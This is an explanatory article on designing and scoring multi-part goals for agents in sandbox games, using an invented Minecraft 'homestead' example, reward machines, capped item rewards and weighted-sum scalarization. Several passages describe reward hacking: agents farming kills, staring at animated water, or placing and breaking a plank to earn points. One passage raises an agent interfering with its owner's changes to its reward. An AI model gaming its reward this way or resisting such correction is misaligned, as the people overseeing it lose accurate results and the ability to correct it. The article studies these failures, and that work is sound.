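# Specifying and measuring multi-part goals for agents in open-ended games

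## What a multi-part goal is, and how game agents are given one

A multi-part goal combines several things that someone wants at once, none of which can fully replace another. Most goals people have in sandbox games are of this kind. Sandbox games, of which Minecraft is the best known, have a large world and no single prescribed objective. Researchers put agents into these games, which are programs that repeatedly observe the world and choose an action. They would like the agents to play roughly as a sensible person would, and a sensible person does many things in an afternoon of Minecraft. It is difficult to get an agent to do all of them when it is guided only by a number or a sentence.

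The homestead goal is an invented example of a multi-part goal. An agent lives in a Minecraft-like world with a village nearby. Its owner wants it to stay alive, keep itself fed, explore its surroundings, build a shelter, and leave the villagers' crops alone. Each of these five aims is a component of the goal. All numbers given for the homestead goal are made up for illustration.

### Rewarding one component does not deliver the others

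If the owner gives the agent points for only one of the five components, the agent can neglect the others. An agent that earns points only for staying alive can dig a hole, seal the top and come out when it is hungry. One that earns them only for eating can take the nearest ripe carrots, even though they belong to the villagers. If the points are only for covering new ground, the agent has no reason to turn back at dusk. If they are only for leaving the crops alone, it can get a perfect score by standing still all game.

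In Crafter, a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the player must keep its health, food, water and rest above zero, and 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, mark its progress. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, trained two agents in Crafter on novelty alone, which is close to a pure "explore" goal. One of them, RND, earned reward for images that a neural network predicted badly. The other, Plan2Explore, looked for situations in which it expected to learn the most. Over a million steps, they drank water in 52.1% and 48.7% of episodes (single games), compared with 9.3% for an agent pressing buttons at random. But they ate a cow in fewer than 1% of episodes, while agents trained for the same number of steps with a reward that covered eating did so in 12 to 26%. RND also woke safely from a sleep in only 7.8% of its episodes,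 compared with 93.6% for the random agent, presumably because "sleep" is one of the 17 buttons.

An agent can learn one component of a goal without being rewarded for it if another component depends on it. Hafner also trained an agent called DreamerV2 for 50 million steps on Crafter's own reward, which is +1 the first time each achievement is unlocked in an episode, +0.1 for each health point gained and -0.1 for each one lost. The agent got no reward for shelter, but it still learned to hide in caves at night, and even to dig its own and close the entrance with stones, which kept the zombies out. The homestead's shelter may partly be learned this way too, but leaving the villagers' crops alone would not be, because nothing else in the goal depends on it and hunger gives the agent a reason to take them.

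### Why sandbox games suit the problem, and what makes them hard

In Minecraft, a player explores a generated three-dimensional world, digs up materials, crafts tools from them and builds whatever they like. The game has no fixed storyline and, as *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts it, "defines no specific reward to maximize". This appeals to researchers because the goal has to come from outside the game and can have as many parts as they want.

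Crafter keeps much of this, and agents train quickly in it. Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter with the same tasks and rules, runs 250 times faster, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a turn-based dungeon game that players control by typing commands. Its official objective is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 generated levels and carry it back out. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026, and Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, knows of no earlier win by a language-model agent. NetHack belongs with the sandbox games here, despite its official objective, because a player must manage health, hunger, equipment and exploration for thousands of turns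 before that objective is within reach.

Long chains of prerequisites make all these games hard. In Crafter, a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, the pickaxe requires a furnace, the furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at a table. According to *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the diamond task in Minecraft involves over 20 sub-goals and often takes hours. *EviCraft* (2026), a recent Minecraft test, has 22 milestones in four phases, and each phase after the first requires items from the one before.

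The chains matter for a multi-part goal because some components require more earlier steps than others. The homestead agent can explore from its first step, but it can build only after it has gathered materials. The agent also has to divide its time between the components, since it can't build while it is walking. The game doesn't specify how much time each component should get.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

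Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical signal. The *state* is the game's situation at one moment. The agent often sees only part of it; in Crafter, it sees a window nine cells wide and seven high. An *action* is one move from a list. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that assigns each available action a probability. After each step, a *reward function* gives the agent a number, the *reward*.

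Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and set just below 1, is the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the homestead agent earns 1 for each step it is alive, and γ is 0.9, its return over three steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

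A discount factor of 0.9 makes the arithmetic easy but is much too low for a long game. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) used 0.999 for NetHack. With that factor, a reward 500 steps away still counts for about 61% of its full value, compared with less than 1% at 0.99. The paper's simplest agent did better as the factor was raised to 0.9995, but its performance collapsed beyond that, probably because estimates of such distant returns become too noisy. On the homestead, the discount factor affects how the agent weighs planting its own field, which feeds it hundreds of steps later, against stealing a carrot, which feeds it now.

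### One number or several

The reward can also be a *reward vector*, a list of numbers with one for each component. For the homestead goal, the five entries are alive, fed, explore, shelter and crops. Here are three steps under a deliberately crude scoring rule, again with γ at 0.9.

| Step | What the agent does | Alive | Fed | Explore | Shelter | Crops | Counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
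| 0 | Walks into a new valley | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Pulls up and eats a villager's carrot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Places a block in the shelter wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| **Return** | | **2.71** | **0.9** | **1** | **0.81** | **−0.9** | |

The five returns sum to 4.52. If the agent had instead gone hungry at step 1 and left the carrot in the ground, the returns for fed and crops would both be 0, and the sum would still be 4.52. The theft and the missed meal therefore have the same sum, even though their return vectors differ.

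A single reward is a vector with one entry, and researchers disagree about whether an agent ever needs more entries. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They also pointed out that a weighted combination rules out some compromises an owner might prefer, and that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the owner's priorities change.

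The reply is persuasive about keeping the entries separate, but an agent that must choose between stealing and going hungry still needs a rule for ranking one vector above another. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Separate entries are much easier to justify when the aim is to find out what an agent is doing, because they contain information that is lost in the total.

Matthews and colleagues defined five rewards in NetHack: for uncovering new parts of the map, going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating, and gaining experience. A controller learned how much each reward should count at any moment. They rewarded eating because hunger rises every turn and starvation is a common way to die.

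### A reward in training, or an instruction in words

There are two main ways to give an agent a goal. One is a reward function, which is code the designer writes to score each step. Training then adjusts the policy over millions or billions of steps until the total reward is high. The agent learns the goal only through those scores, so if the code does not register a trampled field, the policy cannot learn that fields matter. If the designer changes the goal, they must usually train the agent again.

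An agent run by a general language model can take its goal as text. The owner writes "leave the villagers' crops alone", and the model uses what it learned from human writing to work out what that covers. Setting a goal this way takes a minute and requires no training run. But a written goal doesn't produce a score, so someone has to build a separate measure for each component to know how well the agent is doing on it.

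A goal written in words can also be turned into a numerical reward. Fan and colleagues built MineDojo, a research platform on top of Minecraft, with thousands of tasks in plain English. For 1,581 of them, a program can check success in the game's data, for example whether the agent survived a set number of days. Only a small subset also has a hand-written reward function for training, because good ones take a lot of work to write. Another 1,560 are creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, which have no simple test of success. To train agents without hand-written rewards, Fan and colleagues trained a model on narrated YouTube videos to score how well 16 frames of play match a sentence, and used that score as the reward.

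### Left out, neglected, or satisfied on paper only

Suppose the owner of the homestead comes back after a week and finds no shelter. Shelter may never have been in the reward or the instruction. It may have been included, but the agent spent its time on other things. Or the agent may have spent all week placing and breaking the same plank, earning a point each time, so its shelter score is high. These problems need very different fixes.

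A missing component can be hard to notice, because the task's name may suggest that it is included. The Survival task in *EviCraft*, for example, scores an agent by the value of the most advanced milestone it reaches. The agent comes back to life after it dies, so dying loses it time and perhaps equipment, but no points. Instructions in words can also leave out survival. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 agents whose "only criterion" was to defeat Minecraft's Ender Dragon did so, and died 605 times on the way.

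A component of a goal is *neglected* when the agent could raise it but it stays near the level it would have if it were not in the goal. Crafter's reward gives the same +1 for collecting a sapling as for collecting stone. Rainbow, one of the learning methods Hafner tested, collected a sapling in 97.4% of episodes and stone in 0.2%. Random play also almost never collects stone, so rewarding it had almost no effect on Rainbow. DreamerV2, with the same reward and the same number of steps, collected stone in 42.7% of episodes. Hafner warns that an agent of limited capacity may do well on reward by mastering easy tasks and ignoring hard ones. Rainbow's figures fit that description, but Rainbow may also have been unable to do better. DreamerV2 is a different and stronger learner, so its result doesn't show that Rainbow could have collected more stone. A low figure is even weaker evidence of neglect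 when the task is hard for everyone, as with eating a plant one has grown, which no agent did in more than 0.1% of episodes and human experts did in only 8%.

A component is satisfied *on paper only* when its number goes up but what the owner wanted does not happen. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters, because each kill raised the game's score even if they went no deeper.

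An agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red is more similar to the homestead example. Whidden wanted it to explore and rewarded it for each screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the starting room, went outdoors and stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animation kept producing screens that counted as new, and watching them was easier than walking to the next town. The exploration reward climbed steadily, and Whidden found the cause only by looking at where the agent stood. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to send the agent across the rest of the map.

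## Breaking the goal into parts that can be scored

A program can score only what it can detect in the game, so the homestead's owner lists everything they want, decides what type of component each item is, and chooses a game event or state to stand for it. Then they ask how an agent could bring about that event or state without doing what they wanted. They often find a way, and have to choose a better event or state.

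The list will have gaps no matter how careful the owner is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely leave things out because covering every case is impossible or too expensive. It advises designers to assume that the reward will never fully match what people want, and to plan for that.

### Types of component, and events to stand for them

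A *one-off achievement*, such as any of Crafter's 22 achievements, counts only the first time it happens. A *quantity to accumulate*, such as new ground covered, is better the higher it gets. A *target-range component*, such as food, should be neither too low nor too high, because an agent that eats whenever it can wastes its stores. Other components are things the agent should never do, such as damaging the villagers' crops, or things it must do in order, such as going indoors, shutting the door and then sleeping.

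Choosing the wrong type gives the agent the wrong incentive even when the event is right. If shelter is scored as a quantity, the agent can keep earning points by building more huts. If exploring is scored as a one-off achievement, the agent earns nothing more for going beyond the first hill.

The event can be very simple. EleutherAI published a few lines of code for Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft, that set the reward to 1 whenever the player digs up a block with "tree" in its name. An agent trained with rewards like this learned to chop wood, with one of its actions locked to make the task easier. But the code doesn't check where the block came from, so the agent would also earn the reward for digging up a trunk that a neighbour had built into a wall.

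A reward that suits one goal can also be badly wrong for a similar one. *Megaverse* (Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of 3D training worlds, including one where the agent stacks boxes in a building zone. The agent earns 2^h for placing a box at height h, so placing it five levels higher earns 32 times as much. This reward suits the goal of building a tall structure, but on the homestead it would lead the agent to build a tower with nowhere to sleep.

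The table below shows the whole procedure for the homestead goal, using invented events. Shelter has two rows because building one and using one are different types of component.

| Component | Type | First choice of event | How to satisfy it without the intention | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alive | Never do | Health reaches zero | Sit in a sealed hole all week | Keep it, and let the other components draw the agent out |
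| Keep fed | Target range | Food level is between 12 and 18 out of 20 | Eat the villagers' carrots | Keep it, and score the crops separately |
| Explore | Quantity | Agent enters a map square for the first time | Walk away in a straight line and never return | Count new squares only once the agent is back home |
| Build a shelter | One-off | Agent places a block near home | Place and break the same plank | A closed space with a roof and a door exists for the first time |
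| Use the shelter | In order | Agent sleeps indoors | Sleep in a villager's house | Agent builds a shelter, enters it, shuts the door and sleeps |
| Leave crops alone | Never do | Agent breaks a village crop | Jump on the soil, which uproots the plants | Any village crop is lost through something the agent did |

The last row is the hardest to turn into code. Minecraft's villagers harvest their own fields, so a program that just counts the remaining plants would count an ordinary harvest as damage by the agent. The program has to record who or what destroyed each plant.

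The owner should also check whether the agent could do what they wanted without triggering the event. For example, an agent that makes a good home in a natural cave with no door would earn nothing for shelter under the better rule.

### Writing down order and memory

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so it can't reliably score a goal like "build a shelter, then sleep in it". An agent asleep in its own shelter and one asleep in an abandoned hut can look exactly alike, so the reward for this goal has to depend on what happened earlier.

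A *reward machine* adds the missing memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) defines it as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A *labelling function* detects which events have just happened in the game, and the machine then moves to its next state and produces a reward. In the paper's example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine from its first state to its second, and reaching the office from there earns a reward of 1. If the agent steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward.

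A small machine for the homestead might look like this. Any event not listed leaves the state unchanged.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | Agent has 20 planks | Ready to build | 0 |
| Ready to build | Agent completes a shelter | Sheltered | 1 |
| Sheltered | Agent sleeps there until morning | Finished (episode ends) | 1 |
| Any of these three | Agent damages a village crop | Spoiled (episode ends) | 0 |

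An agent that builds and then sleeps earns 2. If it tramples a field after building but before sleeping, it keeps the 1 it has already earned but can't earn another. An agent that moves into an abandoned hut earns nothing, because the machine never reaches "Sheltered".

The policy needs the machine's state as well as the game's as input, or it can't identify which stage it has reached. The reward then again depends only on the current state of the game and machine, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard learning algorithms work as usual under this condition. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the learning algorithm access to the machine itself, so that it can split the task into stages and learn from fewer steps of play.

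*Linear temporal logic* is another way to write such requirements, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to describe sequences of events. The owner could write that the agent always leaves the crops undamaged, eventually has a shelter, and does not sleep until the door is shut. This is compact, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that keeps putting off the shelter does not break the rule until the game ends. Designers can combine the two notations, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) cites methods that derive reward machines from other formal languages and from plain English.

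Reward machines cannot count without an upper bound because they have a finite number of states. In their basic form, they also give a fixed reward for each move, so they can't represent noisy rewards, such as scores from a sometimes inconsistent human judge. *Stochastic Reward Machines* extends them to handle noisy rewards.

### Item rewards with caps

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI trained an agent on online videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The designers worked backwards from the pickaxe through every item needed to make it. They estimated how many of each item a human player would gather, and rewarded the agent for each item it gathered up to that number. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

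| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Most the agent can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
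| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No cap | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No cap | 8 | No limit |

The caps prevent the agent from relying on easy items for reward. Planks can earn a total reward of at most 1. Without that cap, 160 planks would earn as much as a diamond pickaxe, and they are far easier to make. Only diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no cap, because the designers wanted the agent to keep getting them.

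Dividing the reward for each item by the number wanted makes all 20 planks together worth as much as one crafting table. If each plank earned as much as a table, the agent might concentrate on planks and never make the table.

A reward machine could express these caps, but it would need a separate state for every combination of counts. Logs, planks and sticks alone would require 9 × 21 × 17 = 3,213 states. Ordinary code with a counter for each item is much simpler.

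Even this careful table doesn't always reward what the designers intended. They included torches because torches light the area and stop enemies from appearing, but the reward is for obtaining torches, and the trained agent rarely placed them. The order of the rewards can also mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down, but then it leaves behind the crafting table it needs for the stone pickaxe.

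Language-model agents can now follow the whole chain without a reward for each item. The team of Gemini 4 agents that beat the Ender Dragon was given a single goal in words, and Faldor and colleagues used a list of thirteen steps only to report progress. The team had iron tools after 14 minutes and a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld, after an hour and 42 minutes, but beating the dragon took more than 27 hours.

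### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can also write the reward code for a reinforcement learning agent. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a model turns a task description and an image into a reward machine with rewards for sub-goals, such as collecting a key or opening a door. Each state has a text description that is also an input to the policy, so the policy can reuse a skill when a new task has a similar stage.

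*CRAFT* (2025) is about teams of robots, but one of its methods would suit a multi-part goal in a game. It prompts a language model to write the reward as separate named components, for example one for lifting a pot and another for keeping it level. The system then uses each component's learning curve to revise the reward code. With a curve for each of the five components, the homestead's owner could see which one had stopped improving.

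*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) gives language models more freedom by having one decide what new behaviour to look for and another write a reward program for it. The system trains a policy on each program, then scores every policy under every program. It keeps a program only if the policy trained on it scores higher than all the other policies and random play. One test world is a card sandbox with no objective and nine actions, such as drawing, playing and discarding cards. After 15 rounds, the researchers tested the surviving policies on ten card tasks fixed beforehand. A controller trained for 10,000 episodes to switch between those policies did better than policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes.

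*Habitats* invents goals instead of breaking down an existing one, so it doesn't show that a model would split the homestead goal correctly. Its checks reject only code that won't run and rewards that no policy can learn, so a reward for sleeping in a villager's house would pass. But scoring every policy under every reward would be useful on the homestead. For example, it would show how many crops a policy destroys when it has been trained only on food.

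### Parts that no game event captures

Some wishes don't correspond to any event in the game that can be scored. For example, the owner might want the shelter to be a nice house, which can't be judged by counting blocks.

One option is to ask people. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set four Minecraft tasks that they expected to be hard to write reward code for:

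- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen in a village and herd a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village, without damaging the village

Each task came as a paragraph of English with no reward function. To judge the results, people watched two agents and chose the one that did better. The last task closely resembles the homestead's shelter and crops components. The waterfall task is scored partly by an event and partly by human judgement, since a program can detect the snowball the agent throws to "take" its picture, and people decide whether the view is any good.

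Shah and colleagues argue that a reward function should count as evidence of what the designer wants, because an agent that treats it as the whole truth will also follow its mistakes. They also warn that human raters may overlook things that matter or give too much weight to things that don't. For example, a rater who is focused on the roof of a house may not notice flattened carrots in the village. Asking about the house and the village separately would help.

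Human judgements are also expensive, and training can require an enormous number of them. A model can do some of the judging instead. Fan and colleagues' video model, for example, scores how well a clip matches a sentence, and Bolouri and colleagues describe Motif, which builds a reward from a language model's feedback. They also warn that learned rewards are brittle and that agents can over-optimise them. Over millions of training steps, an agent has many chances to find a house that gets a high score even though the owner dislikes it.

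The owner can also show the agent a picture of the goal. In July 2026, the robotics company Pantograph published Pan, a Minecraft model that takes an image as its goal. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) explains how Pan learned without a reward function. Training treats a later frame of a video as the goal the player was pursuing at an earlier moment. The model learns to estimate roughly how likely a goal frame is to appear later. It then learns which actions to take from a smaller set of recordings that include the players' actions. According to Alex, one of the company's founders, Pan learned from about 500,000 hours of video. Its goal images include a house with a new wooden floor, a longer cobblestone wall and a harvested and replanted field.

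A picture of a finished house conveys its style far better than a formula does, but it shows only one view at one moment. A front wall with nothing behind it could match the picture, and so could a perfect house whose builder stripped a field just outside the frame. Rules about what the agent must never do are particularly hard to show in a picture.

### What happens to the parts left out

All these methods leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what follows from this in a simplified world.

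The world has *attributes*, and the agent's owner is better off when any of them rises. The agent receives a *proxy*, a reward that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, which limits how far they can rise together. Each has a floor it can't fall below. The agent continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

If the world settles down under these conditions, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its floor. The agent can lower it a little and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That raises the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. This holds even if the proxy doesn't penalize the omitted attribute, as long as the agent can use the freed resources.

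In an invented example with two attributes, exploring and shelter, the homestead agent has 100 hours. Reaching a score of x in either attribute takes x² hours, so each extra point takes longer than the last. The owner values the sum of the two scores, but the reward counts only the exploring score.

| Explore | Hours exploring | Shelter | Hours on shelter | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
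| 2.8 | 8 | 9.6 | 92 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 36 | 8 | 64 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 50 | 7.07 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 64 | 6 | 36 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 92 | 2.8 | 8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At first, training on the incomplete reward helps, because the agent was exploring too little. Past the midpoint it does harm, even though the reward is still climbing. The last 0.4-point gain in exploring comes with a 2.8-point loss in shelter for the owner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a content recommender with four attributes. The proxy covers two of them, and users eventually lose out whichever two the designers choose.

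In the table, the damage stops at 10 because shelter can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers worlds where the floor is much lower. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad for the owner. This holds, for example, when the benefits and costs of the attributes add up and each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses. When this requirement is met, the owner ends up below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

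The paper proposes two main remedies. One is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the owner. On the homestead, this would protect the shelter but prevent any extra exploring, because there are no spare hours. It is also difficult to hold a long list of attributes constant when nobody has written them down.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each check, the owner rewards whichever activity would add the most benefit if given a little more of the shared resource. At the top of the table, another hour of exploring adds about 0.18 points and another hour on the shelter adds about 0.05, so the owner rewards exploring. At 7.07 the two gains are equal, and it is time to stop. This works only if the agent does not waste resources, change the world faster than the owner can check it, or interfere with the owner's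 changes to the proxy. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises. Such limits can help because, as the table shows, an agent that stopped halfway would have done its owner some good.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in a real game. Floors are often not very low, since a village can lose no more than all its crops. More is not always better, since food has a target range. Once a capped reward stops rising, the agent may have hours left over, although it earns no reward for spending them on the shelter. Many agents also learn too poorly to maximize any reward.

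The biggest difference from the theorem is that components in a game often help each other. In the theorem, raising one attribute always uses resources that could have gone to another. In Crafter, DreamerV2 built shelters because they kept it alive, so training on the reward produced more shelter even though the reward did not include it. The villagers' crops are much closer to the theorem, because a hungry agent can turn them directly into something it is rewarded for and gains nothing by leaving them in the ground.

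## Adding the parts up with weights

Training needs a single number to raise, so a designer with several component rewards has to combine them. Researchers call this *scalarization*. The simplest method is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. For two components, exploring and building, with a weight w between 0 and 1, the formula is:

combined reward = w × exploring + (1 − w) × building

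The weights act like prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. If each weight is the price per kilo of one mineral, the weighted sum is the value of everything the mine produces. A trampled carrot and a night indoors have no market price, so the homestead's owner has to make up the weights.

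### Why weighted sums are so common

A weighted sum comes out the same whether the designer weights the rewards at every step or the returns at the end. In the three homestead steps scored earlier, the agent explored at step 0 and placed a shelter block at step 2, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its returns were 1 for exploring and 0.81 for building. With weights of 0.7 for exploring and 0.3 for building, the weighted sum of the returns is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.943. Weighting each step first gives rewards of 0.7, 0 and 0.3, and their discounted sum is 0.7 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.3, which is also 0.943.

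The designer can therefore combine the rewards at each step and give the result to any unmodified standard learning algorithm. Roijers and colleagues add that for any set of weights, at least one of the best policies chooses actions from the current state alone, without randomness.

Most other rules lack this property. Suppose the designer scores the agent by its worse component. If the agent earns 3 for exploring at one step and 3 for building at the next, its lower component score is 0 at each step, so its step scores add up to 0. But the lower of its two component totals is 3. Standard algorithms assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, so a rule like this needs special methods.

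*GraphAllocBench*, a 2026 set of test problems, attributes the popularity of weighted sums to their simplicity. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that some methods that seem quite different are also weighted sums in effect. For example, one type of method sets limits on some components but in practice enforces those limits by adjusting the weights during training.

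### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose training on the homestead could produce three policies, each with an invented score out of 10 for exploring and for building. The explorer scores (10, 0) because it walks all week. The builder never leaves its building site and scores (0, 10). The all-rounder does some of each but wastes so many hours walking back to the site that it scores only (4, 4).

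One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies are on the front, since switching from any one to another gains on one component and loses on the other. A policy scoring (3, 2) would not be on it, because the all-rounder scores higher on both components.

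The table shows each policy's weighted sum. The last column is for a better all-rounder, which would exist only if the game made the two activities easier to combine.

| Weight on exploring | Explorer (10, 0) | Builder (0, 10) | All-rounder (4, 4) | Better all-rounder (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

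The all-rounder at (4, 4) never has the highest weighted sum. Its sum is 4 whatever the weights are, while the explorer's is 10w and the builder's is 10(1 − w). Those two sums add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more.

A graph with exploring on the horizontal axis and building on the vertical axis shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it slides away from the origin without tilting. The all-rounder can never be that policy, because it lies on the origin's side of the straight line between the explorer and the builder. The policies that the sliding line can touch last, for some choice of weights, make up the *convex hull*. A weighted sum can find only these policies, so it misses any that lie in a dent between them.

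The better all-rounder at (6, 6) lies beyond that line, so it can win, but only when 6 is greater than both 10w and 10(1 − w), which means w must be between 0.4 and 0.6. An all-rounder at (8, 8) would win anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The range of workable weights therefore depends on how good a compromise the game allows, which the designer usually doesn't know before training.

A small change in a weight can also change the result suddenly. If the better all-rounder is available, raising the weight on exploring from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing, because the builder still wins, but raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 takes the exploring score from 0 to 6. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn designers that an engineer who wants twice the power output from a control system can't get it simply by doubling the reward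 for power.

Some fronts have no dents. In the earlier example with 100 hours to divide between exploring and shelter, each extra point took longer than the last, and the front was a quarter circle bulging outwards. For every point on a front like that, there are weights that select it. Weights of 3/7 and 4/7, for instance, select a score of 6 for exploring and 8 for shelter. Dents tend to appear when splitting time between two activities wastes some of it, as it does for an agent that keeps walking back to its building site.

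### Neglect as the correct answer

A *corner solution* is a policy that maximizes one component and leaves another at or near zero. If the homestead's owner sets the weight on exploring at 0.7 and only the three original policies are available, the best policy is the explorer, which builds nothing. Building is neglected in the sense defined earlier, because the agent could have scored 4 on it but does no better than if the reward had left building out.

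But the training worked correctly. The explorer is the optimum of the reward the owner wrote, so a better algorithm or a longer run would only find it more reliably. If the owner responds by lowering the weight on exploring to 0.4, the agent builds all week and never explores. No setting in between produces the all-rounder. In the result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, a component falls to its floor because the reward omits it, whereas here the explorer does no building even though the reward gives building a positive weight.

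The owner may have good reasons to prefer the all-rounder. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one of two minerals, a site with the other, or a poorer site with both. The mine owner might choose the poorer site to keep two sets of clients at least partly satisfied, even if no pair of prices would make it the most valuable. Someone with this preference is using a rule that is not a weighted sum, whether or not they have written it down.

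### Taking turns and tossing coins

An agent can sometimes beat a poor compromise by alternating between extremes. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White with a single state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a return of 10 on each component, while alternating between the other two gives about 15.8 and 14.2. Alternating is better on both components whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

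Switching carries no penalty in White's example, but on the homestead it takes hours of walking, which is why the all-rounder scores so badly. The owner could avoid this walking by switching only between games. A *mixture policy* picks one of several policies at random at the start of each game and keeps it until the end. If a coin toss decides between the explorer and the builder, the average score is (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both components.

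Mixing policies fills in the dents in the Pareto front when only average scores matter. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same once policies may act at random. A designer can then train only the policies on the hull and mix neighbouring ones to get any compromise between them. The policies need to be neighbours because, if the better all-rounder exists, tossing a coin between the explorer and the builder averages (5, 5), which is worse than the all-rounder's (6, 6).

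However, the weighted sum gives the agent no reason to mix. With equal weights, the explorer, the builder and every mixture of the two score exactly 5, so training could end with any of them. The designer has to train the two policies separately and add the coin toss.

The bigger problem, as *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) explains, is that a mixture reaches its intended balance only over a large number of runs. An owner with a hundred homesteads who pools all the maps and buildings may be happy with that. An owner with one homestead will come back after a week to find either no shelter or no map. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for commuters, who may want cost and comfort to balance over many journeys or on every one, and say that the two cases need different methods. In some settings, choosing at random is itself unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention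 choosing a patient's treatment that way.

### A test with many sets of weights

A designer could try many sets of weights and keep all the resulting policies. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this approach in two small grid games, averaging results over ten runs.

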